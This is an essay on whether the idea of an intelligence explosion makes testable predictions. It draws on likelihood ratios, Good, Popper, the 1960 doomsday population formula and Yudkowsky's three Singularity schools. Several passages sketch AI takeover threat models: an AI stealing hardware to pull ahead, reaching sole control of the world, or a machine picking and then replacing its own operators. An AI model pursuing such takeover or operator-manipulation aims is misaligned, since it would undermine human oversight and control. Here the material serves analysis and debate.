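# Does the idea of an intelligence explosion make predictions?

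## What does it mean for a claim to constrain expectations?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. People who take the idea seriously use it to explain how AI could quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many of them fear that this would lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the human future against human wishes. Critics object that the idea explains nothing, because "it will be more intelligent than us" is compatible with any future, and "magic" would explain just as much. Defenders answer that they can predict where such a process ends without predicting the steps.

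Recursive self-improvement is a narrower term. It refers only to the feedback in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors, whether or not progress speeds up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might stay steady or slow down even if AI systems do all the research. So a person can expect recursive self-improvement but doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. A person can also fear an AI takeover without expecting either.

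Whether the critics are right depends on what it takes for a claim to have content. One test is which outcomes the claim rules out. Someone who says that "by the end of 2028, software efficiency will be doubling in under three months" is wrong if the doubling still takes eight months at that date, and anyone with the measurements can check. (Software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power; when it doubles, the same result takes half the computation.) It is hard to name an outcome that would show "AI will improve itself and leave us behind" to be false. A program that tunes its own settings improves itself, in a sense, and chess programs left human players behind long ago, so someone could say the claim has already come true. If nothing dramatic has happened by 2050, someone could still say that it hasn't happened yet.

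Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, hold that all predictions constrain expectations of the future. Someone who believes a prediction expects to see different outcomes from someone who disbelieves it. A claim therefore constrains expectations if a believer should give some observable outcome a different probability than a disbeliever does. The old dispute about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it fails this test. One party says that it does, because the air vibrates, and the other says that it doesn't, because nobody has the experience of hearing. Both expect a recorder in the forest to pick up a crash, so they disagree only about what the word "sound" means.

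### The test in numbers

Let hypothesis A be that AI systems doing AI research are speeding progress up, and hypothesis B that they are not. Pick an outcome that anyone could check, say that the doubling time of software efficiency halves within two years. Suppose that this outcome has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Two years pass and it happens. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and it tells each person how far to move:

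new odds of A against B = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who began at even odds should now be at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Someone who began at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, should now be at 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. They still disagree, but both have multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio, 4. According to statistics notes from the University of Edinburgh, observations change the odds only through this ratio.

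If the doubling time does not halve, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and our two people's confidence in A drops to 20 per cent and to just under 3 per cent. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of halving and not halving must add up to one, so an outcome can count for A only if its absence would count against A.

A claim is empty, in a precise sense, if people who believe it and people who disbelieve it give the same probability to every outcome. The ratio of their probabilities is then 1 whatever happens, so no observation will change anyone's mind about the claim.

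A claim that fits every outcome can lose support to a rival even when nothing contradicts it. Suppose progress might slow, hold steady or speed up, and a theory fits all three equally well. It must then assign each a probability of one third. If a rival assigns 0.8 to "hold steady" and progress does hold steady, the likelihood ratio of the first theory to the rival is 1/3 divided by 0.8, or about 0.42, so the evidence favors the rival.

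Good did more than name the intelligence explosion: he also spent decades on this ratio. He had it from Alan Turing, whose main statistical assistant he was in 1941, when both men were breaking German ciphers. According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Turing spoke of the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis and worked with its logarithm, so that separate pieces of evidence add up where the factors would multiply. Good's name for the logarithm was weight of evidence. The unit is the deciban, a tenth of a "ban", after the town of Banbury, where a printer produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores:

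weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ (likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans, a ratio of one quarter is about −6, and a ratio of 1 is 0. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good estimated that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest amount of evidence that human judgement can perceive, so 6 decibans is no more than noticeable. A second, independent result of the same size would bring the total to 12 decibans, a factor of 16.

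Turing also used the measure to judge how informative a test would be before anyone ran it. In the example, if A is true, there is a 0.8 chance of gaining 6 decibans and a 0.2 chance of losing 6, so the test should yield 3.6 decibans on average. Good gives Turing's general result that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, and is zero only when every possible outcome carries no weight. No test can add weight to a claim without content, but a true claim with content should gain weight from tests in the long run, though any one test may point the wrong way (here, one time in five).

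### Dormitive virtue and phlogiston

Empty claims do harm mainly because they can seem informative. In a comedy by Molière, a physician says that a sleeping drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency" (more often translated as "dormitive virtue"). This is phrased as an explanation, but a listener who accepts it learns nothing about the right dose, which other substances would work, or what could block the effect.

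Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the intelligence explosion, tells the joke in his 2007 essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*. His main target is vitalism, the doctrine that a special force, *élan vital*, sets living matter apart from dead matter. Yudkowsky gives four signs of a mysterious answer. First, it stops curiosity instead of guiding what one expects to see. Second, it has no moving parts, only a substance or force that nobody breaks down further. Third, the people who offer it are proud of their ignorance. Fourth, the phenomenon remains as mysterious as it was before. The first two signs bear directly on the likelihood test, since a mechanism with parts usually gives different probabilities to different outcomes. The third does not, because people can be proud in this way and still hold a theory with plenty of content.

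A companion essay, *Fake Causality*, describes the habit of explaining events only after they happen. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. According to Yudkowsky, they watched a flame go out in a closed vessel and then said that the air had become saturated with phlogiston, but they had not predicted that the flame would go out. The theory could also have explained a flame that kept burning. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when an explanation is given, so a fact that everyone already knew can still support a theory, as long as nobody adjusted the theory's probabilities to fit the fact. But people make such adjustments without noticing, and predicting in advance is a good guard against that.

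The historical examples don't fit the moral neatly. A reader of *Fake Causality* objected that phlogiston theory did make a falsifiable prediction, that phlogiston has mass, and that chemists gave the theory up because of it. A blog comment is weak evidence about the history of chemistry, but the logic is sound. If burning drives off a substance with mass, the products should weigh less than what was burned. Vitalism has the same problem. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* reports that the doctrine was seriously damaged when Friedrich Wöhler synthesized urea, a product of living bodies, from ordinary chemicals. Readers pointed out that no result can count against a doctrine that forbids nothing. Yudkowsky partly agreed, replying that every such doctrine forbids one experience, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation.

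He could have granted that *élan vital* constrained some expectations. It implied that a chemist could not make urea without a living body, which turned out to be wrong. But it gave nobody a reason to expect that a moving hand would produce heat rather than absorb it, so its likelihood ratio on that question was 1. Whether a claim constrains expectations therefore depends on which outcome we are considering and which rival claim we compare it with. Even the dormitive virtue is informative if the rival view is that patients fall asleep because the doctor told them they would. It places the cause in the drug, and someone could test that by giving patients the drug without telling them. "Intelligence" may well be similar, uninformative as an answer to some questions and informative as an answer to others.

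### Forbidding an outcome and making it improbable

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known demand that theories risk being refuted. He held that a scientific theory is "prohibitive", as the law of conservation of energy is in ruling out perpetual motion machines, so that a single working one would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that the contrast between Einstein and the psychoanalysts impressed him. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which the physics of the day made highly improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict Freud's or Adler's theories. He thought this was their fatal weakness, though their supporters saw it as a strength. He still thought such theories might contain real insight, but not in a testable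 form.

Popper objected to Marxism for a different reason. He held that it began as a testable theory, but that after its predictions failed, its followers added assumptions until it agreed with the facts. A theory can lose its content over time in this way. A forecast of an intelligence explosion also gradually loses its content if the forecaster moves the date each time it passes, unless he says in advance how many times he will move it. This is why Popper required the parties to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

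Taken literally, though, the demand that a claim forbid something is too strict for nearly all claims about AI, because they are claims about probability. Good uses the example of a loaded die that shows a six one time in three instead of one in six. The hypothesis "this die is loaded" forbids no sequence of throws, since even a loaded die could go a hundred throws without a six. Yet the hypothesis is easy to test. Each six favours it by a factor of 2, about 3 decibans, and each other face counts against it by a factor of 4/5, about 1 deciban. A hundred throws with 33 sixes would multiply the odds that the die is loaded by more than 2,700.

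Philosophers disagree about what to call this. Elliott Sober accepts that a theory is refuted when it strictly implies an outcome that does not occur, but he has asked whether "falsification" is still the right word when the theory only makes outcomes more or less probable. The blog post *Comment on Falsification* (2012) argues that it is, since otherwise the critical attitude would apply only to trivial claims. It adds that observations and background assumptions can be wrong in any case. Part of this disagreement is only about the word, but part is about the role of rival hypotheses. Any exact sequence of a hundred throws is very improbable, whatever the die, so a low probability counts against a hypothesis only if another hypothesis makes the same sequence more probable.

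Sober built a criterion of testability on such contrasts. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that it has odd consequences (if one group is justified in believing a claim, then every group is) and that its limits on background assumptions are too weak. These objections count against a general definition of testability. They count much less against the practice of testing two stated hypotheses against each other on a stated outcome, which is enough for claims about an intelligence explosion. But the question of whether the idea makes predictions is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative it is being compared with.

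Popper said that the degree to which evidence supports a theory is not itself a probability, and he called this one of the most interesting findings in the philosophy of knowledge. This amused Good, who remarked that a dozen British codebreakers had taken it for granted eighteen years earlier and had a better formula than Popper's.

### Kinds of prediction, and three faults

Predictions about AI come in several forms, and the form decides when anyone can check them. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish four.

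| Type | An example from their study | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | Within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists | The decade ends and scientists still do the work |
| Scenarios | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Someone builds it and employment holds up |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI | A faithful simulation runs and shows no intelligence |
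| Issues and metastatements, including claims of impossibility | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology | Somebody builds one without it |

"If AI systems do the research, progress will speed up" is a scenario. Until AI systems do a good share of the research, no observation bears on it directly, so a sceptic can't refute it by pointing out that progress has not sped up. Claims of impossibility ought to be the boldest, since they rule out so much, but some of them rule out less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds, for instance, argued from a mathematical theorem that there is no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this leaves room for a program that beats every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet. The argument therefore barely constrains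 expectations about AI, which shows that sceptics, too, can make claims that fit almost any outcome.

When people complain that a claim "makes no predictions," they can mean three different faults. One is vagueness. Nobody, including the claim's author, has specified how probable different outcomes would be if it were true, so there is no ratio to compute. "AI will improve itself and leave us behind" is vague in this way. Fixing this means extracting a definite claim from the vague one. Armstrong and colleagues warn that this takes some honesty, because it is tempting to inflate an opponent's claim and trim one's own. The result is usually a weaker claim than the original seemed to be.

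A claim may instead be definite and false. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. The proposal was definite enough to be proved wrong, and so was not empty. It did turn out to be wrong, though Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The same claim cannot be both unfalsifiable and refuted, but critics sometimes make both charges. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, examines the standard charges that creationism is unfalsifiable and that the imperfect adaptations in nature refute it, and finds problems with each.

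A claim may also be definite but untestable for now, because it assigns clear probabilities to something that nobody can observe yet. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was normal for AI forecasts, because they concerned a machine that nobody had built or planned in detail. One response is to wait. Another, which they recommend wherever possible, is to tie the distant claim to something nearer. For example, someone who expects AI systems to speed up research once they do all of it would also say what should be visible when they do a tenth of it.

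## Where did the idea of an intelligence explosion come from, and what did it replace?

Before the idea of an intelligence explosion, several accounts of sudden progress were based on historical trends. People noticed that history was speeding up, drew a curve through the past and extended it to see where it led. These accounts were more ordinary than the critic Alexander Kruel implies when he remarks that people used to explain sudden progress by "magic". Two of the curves ended in a date, which makes them easier to check than most of what came later.

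### Henry Adams and the square root

The American historian Henry Adams dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams compared human thought to a substance that passes from ice to water to steam, with each change of phase coming sooner than the last. He had some evidence of acceleration. He estimated that the force society commanded, whether measured in horsepower, calories or volts, grew a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, which is ten doublings.

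To get dates, Adams borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. The average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before, and each phase lasts the square root of the number of years that the previous one lasted. He began the "mechanical" phase in 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and ended it in 1900. The religious phase before it must then have lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The phases to come would be very short:

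electric phase: √300 ≈ 17.5 years, ending in 1917

ethereal phase: √17.5 ≈ 4 years, ending in 1921

Adams wrote that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years.

Both years have passed, but Adams left almost completely open what should have happened in them. He suggested that the current of thought might stop, leaving a long stationary period, or that humanity might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly.

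Even the dates depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, because Adams took the square root of a length of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase should have ended in 1905. If he had counted in decades, it should have ended in about 1955. Adams also allowed that a physicist might end the mechanical phase around 1870, when the dynamo arrived. His rule would then put the limit of thought at about 1890, almost twenty years before he wrote the essay.

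### Doomsday on a Friday

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It gave a formula for the world's population.

In the usual models, a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. The three researchers suggested that human beings are different. People communicate, so a larger population can act as a larger coalition against nature, and it may grow faster. If N is the number of people, their assumption was:

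dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. If k is 1, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, so twice as many people grow twice as fast. Money at compound interest takes the same time over every doubling. In this model each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit in before a definite date. The solution is:

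N = K / τ^k

where τ (tau) is the number of years left until that date and K is another constant. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and a date of 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026. The typical error of the fit was about 7 per cent. Naming the day was partly a joke, since they put an uncertainty of five and a half years on the date, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

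In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained, and in the middle of 2000, 26.37 years:

1960: 179 billion / 66.37^0.99 = 179 billion / 63.6 ≈ 2.8 billion

2000: 179 billion / 26.37^0.99 = 179 billion / 25.5 ≈ 7.0 billion

| Year | Formula | Actual population, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
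| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| October 2026 | 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula predicted world population well for more than thirty years. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date. Population then fell behind the formula, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000.

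The formula's precise prediction has already failed, although in early October 2026 its date is still five weeks away. The formula now gives about two hundred times too many people. Postponing the date by the full five and a half years, with the other constants unchanged, would still give more than 30 billion.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the total population did. The formula requires population to grow by 0.99/τ a year, which rises from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to almost 3.8 per cent in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3 per cent by 2000. The population had at first grown faster than the formula required, and this lead hid the slowdown for about two decades. Changes in the growth rate are therefore a better guide to whether a runaway process is under way than the size of the total.

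*End of the world in 2026?* says the curve failed because it included no limit on resources. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking outlet, says population growth has slowed since the 1960s mainly because birth rates have fallen. The second explanation fits better. If shortages had slowed growth, death rates should have risen, but they fell over these decades, and parents had fewer children.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that population would approach infinity on that date only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", and a defender could say that the condition was not met. The paper also concluded, "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep up with human needs for at least three more generations, which has held up rather well. But the feedback loop required people to go on having as many children as well as producing enough food for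 a growing population, and birth rates fell.

### Machines that overtake their makers

Another line of thought, older than Adams's, focused on machines. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the writer Samuel Butler argued that people were building their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that "in the course of ages" humanity would find itself the inferior race. He recommended destroying every machine immediately. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes Butler at the start of a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines. lukeprog is a pseudonym of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI.

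Butler predicted that machines would eventually dominate humans, but he expected this to take ages, with humans making all the improvements to the machines. No observation in his lifetime, or for a long time after it, could have counted strongly against his prediction.

Alan Turing expected a shorter wait before machines surpassed people. In a 1951 talk quoted in *Irony with a Point*, he thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." Machines would not die, and they would improve quickly because they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He didn't mention machines that design better machines, and he didn't estimate how long the process would take.

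*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) reproduces another remark Turing made that year, in which he considered turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even if this kept the machines subservient, people should feel greatly humbled. In 1970, Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

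The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to describing the feedback process. In lectures in 1949, he proposed that automata have a critical level of complexity. A machine below this threshold can produce only machines simpler than itself, but above it production can become "explosive", with each automaton building others that are more complex and more capable. If he was right, efforts at self-improvement should peter out below the threshold and keep going above it, which someone could check. But von Neumann did not say where the threshold lay or how long each step would take.

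His name is also attached to the word "singularity". In 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, often because it becomes infinite, as the 1960 population formula does at its date. Ulam mentioned neither a date nor thinking machines. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who later made the word famous, concedes that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind. One friend's recollection of a conversation isn't enough to establish what von Neumann expected.

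### Good's argument

Good had the main idea by 1959. Once a machine is good enough, he wrote then, it can be put to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The famous version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out an argument that goes, in effect:

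1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded from this that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition.

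Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. He started from a machine that already far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, rather than one as clever as a person, so human intelligence is behind before any explosion begins. The inference that this machine could design better ones is then fairly strong. If human designers could produce it, and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless their first success happened to be the best possible design.

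Good left a larger gap when he said that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because he did not say how much better each machine would be than the one before it. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second scores 150, and each later gain is half the previous one, giving 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 200. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the premise that would rule this out, which is that a gain in intelligence yields an equal gain in the systems that it can design.

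Good also left out how long each step takes. If every machine is twice as good as its predecessor but needs two years to design the next, the result is steady exponential growth, which the computer chip industry managed for decades with human designers. If the first step takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months and so on, the whole infinite series fits into four years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the point in general form. Ability cannot become infinite at a finite date if each generation takes a fixed time, however fast the improvements grow, but it can if the generation time shrinks towards zero, even when every improvement is the same size. (Nobody expects literal infinity, since physical limits would intervene. The result concerns the shape of the curve on the way there.)

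So the 1965 argument gives a reason to expect a sequence of better machines, but it doesn't establish whether the sequence will take an afternoon or a century, or whether it will level off. Whether there is an explosion at all depends on both.

Elsewhere in the paper, Good made the more definite prediction that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. No such machine existed in 1965, and for much of the time since, many researchers would have favored hand-written rules, but the most capable AI systems today are large neural networks. Although Good predicted an intelligence explosion, he declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

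Good also wrote that it was more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Suppose "more probable than not" meant 0.6, and a sceptic at the time would have said 0.05. The likelihood ratio for Good's forecast against the sceptic's is then 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, which is −3.8 decibans on Good's own scale. That is noticeable evidence, though far from a refutation, against his forecast of when the first machine would exist. It doesn't count against his argument for an explosion, which was about what would happen afterwards.

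In November 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a forecast to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. According to the magazine, he expected a machine with an ordinary person's general intelligence by some time between 1973 and 1978. The machine would then start to educate itself, reach the level of a genius within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Minsky later maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, so the forecast is poor evidence of what he believed. It still has more content than Good's argument, because it gives both a start date and a speed for the process. The start date had proved wrong by 1979 at the latest. The speed remained untested, because no such machine existed.

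### Three schools under one name

By the 2000s, people were using "the Singularity" for most of these ideas at once. In September 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them into three schools in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute. He said each school had a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect the next decades to bring only as much change as the last ones will expect too little. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045, according to the forum LessWrong.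 The forecasts by Adams and in the 1960 paper were similar but used steeper curves. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes infinite, so Kurzweil's singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

Yudkowsky named the second school after the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets could. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The intelligence explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, starts from a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology and technology may produce more intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one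 further improvement of similar size, like a chain of nuclear fissions, until the process reaches physical limits.

| School | What it tells people to expect | What would count against the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Trends continue smoothly past human-level AI | A sharp bend in the trend, up or down |
| Event horizon | No forecast beyond smarter-than-human minds is any good | A forecast about that period that comes true by more than luck |
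| Intelligence explosion | Progress speeds up greatly once AI systems do the improving | AI systems do the improving and progress keeps its old pace |

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the second school, which holds that such forecasts are impossible, and the third, which expects machines that think at the speed of transistors to break the trend. The first and third schools could be told apart within a few years. If performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 3.4 in three and a half years. If the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, it grows by a factor of 8 in the same time. No single measurement could support both schools. But when all three are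 called "the Singularity", almost any eventful future will seem to confirm it.

Vinge's own position was more mixed than the school that Yudkowsky based on it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) accepted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence and held that old models would have to be discarded when it came. He also gave a range of dates, because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising machines "in thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

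Before the Singularity, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, true technological unemployment to finally arrive, and even the most radical ideas to quickly become commonplace. He also imagined what people would see if no Singularity was coming. If the brain had far more computing power than most people assumed, or if machine minds were impossible, hardware performance should begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further gains.

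This test was good in principle but hard to apply, because Vinge had not said which curve he meant. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and the total amount of computation kept growing. Still, Vinge had made several predictions, even though his school of thought supposedly holds that prediction fails. He thought the time after the event was unknowable, but claims about the period leading up to it can still be tested.

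### Why researchers changed the name

Around 2010, academics still used "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis, Chalmers (2010) writes that the intelligence explosion "is now often known as the 'singularity'", and he chose the popular word for his title. But the word was taking on many meanings, as Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) shows. Some of the definitions, in Yudkowsky's view, were not even theses. One old FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. That definition identifies a moment but gives no reason to expect anything in particular before or after it.

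In 2012 Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a survey of the case, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", and early in 2013 the Singularity Institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general speedup of the economy or of technology, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity.'" Yudkowsky's example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run simulations of scanned human brains and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. That would be a speedup, but the model contains no mind smarter than existing people and doesn't address whether such a mind could invent a still smarter one. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to the field, notes that people used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community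 no longer uses it much.

Under the narrower term, a world of simulated brains or of smooth exponential growth under human direction would no longer count as a success for the theory. This adds only modest content, because the new term doesn't supply the two quantities that Good left out. Anders Sandberg surveyed the existing models of technological speedup in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Three years later, Yudkowsky agreed that very little had changed.

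Yudkowsky illustrated what was missing with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that its chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. This depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. When the reactor ran, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. Fermi could predict this because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, so nobody should expect to predict the point at which its improvement becomes self-sustaining. He thought people probably can't know the date of an intelligence explosion.

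In one respect, then, the new theory is harder to test than those it replaced. The calendar was enough to refute the 1960 formula, and it can still refute Kurzweil and Vinge, but not a scenario without a date. What Yudkowsky proposed in place of dates was that each side write down its assumptions about the returns on improving intelligence, precisely enough for past observations to rule some of them out. He sketched three cases himself, taking care to call them points on a spectrum:

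- In the "fizzle", returns shrink so fast that even machines as able as von Neumann are not worth their cost. AI does not replace most skilled mental work, and chip progress stops because faster chips achieve little more than slower ones.
- In the "combustion", AI systems take over a growing share of the world's mental work, and growth accelerates gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles in between a month and a year.
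- In the "explosion", the first system to get lasting returns from improving itself pulls far ahead, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more hardware, before anyone has had time to build new chip factories.

People can tell the fizzle from combustion and explosion fairly early by checking whether AI systems do skilled work more cheaply than humans. Combustion and explosion are much harder to tell apart at first, because both begin with AI systems contributing a little to AI research, then a little more.

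## Is "because it is more intelligent" an explanation?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky gives emergence, the idea that complex behaviour arises from the interaction of many simple parts, as a present-day example of a theory as empty as vitalism. He accepts saying that X emerges from Y if Y is a specific model, as when physicists derive chemistry from the interactions between atoms. He objects to people who call intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" and think they have explained it, although they can predict nothing new about minds.

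In March 2012 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, rewrote Yudkowsky's essay almost sentence by sentence, replacing "emergence" with "intelligence". His version, *The Futility of Intelligence*, is partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, but the complaint is serious. Kruel had often heard people say that an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would have "a genuine intelligence advantage", as if that explained the advantage. He didn't mind people saying that a machine is thinking about how to sort a list, provided that they name the procedure, such as quicksort. Without a procedure, he thought, "intelligence" is a mysterious answer by Yudkowsky's own criteria.

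### Deleting the word, or replacing it with "magic"

Kruel borrowed two exercises from Yudkowsky. One is to delete the word "intelligence" from a sentence and see whether the meaning changes. Suppose someone says that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology (here, machines that build things molecule by molecule). Without the reference to intelligence, the sentence says that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, which seems to mean the same thing.

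The other exercise is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". Kruel's example is an AI that uses its superior intelligence to become vastly superhuman and reach "singleton status", meaning sole control of the world, within weeks. Kruel suggests that this story fits exactly the same outcomes with either word.

Some good explanations fail the deletion test. We can delete the speed from "The cheetah will win by using its speed to reach the finishing line first" without losing anything, yet speed is why cheetahs win races. A word can fail the test only because the rest of the sentence already implies it. An AI that invents nanotechnology before any human does must be good at inventing things, so "superhuman intelligence" adds little.

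One of Kruel's readers showed this with an example that leaves the means open. Suppose someone claims that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to take over the world by doing something no human can foresee. Without the mention of intelligence, the claim is only that the AI will do something unforeseeable and end up in control. But most unforeseeable acts wouldn't have that result. If one in a million would, an AI that chose at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. Something has to pick out the few plans that would succeed, and the reader argued that we need a name for it. Naming this ability isn't evidence that any particular AI has it, but the claim is much less plausible when intelligence is left out.

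The magic test has a different weakness. Intelligence, unlike magic, has limits. However intelligent a system is, it should be no better than anyone else at guessing fair coin tosses. Another reader brought up checkers, in which perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a person following a known solution could hold any opponent to a draw, however clever. Someone who believed in magic would have no reason to expect either result. "Intelligence" and "magic" therefore lead us to assign different probabilities to some outcomes, which is enough to constrain expectations.

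Kruel's example does show, though, that a forecast of speed needs its own argument. Changing the word to "magic" leaves "within weeks" just as well supported as before, because nothing about superior intelligence implies weeks rather than decades.

### What "intelligent" rules out

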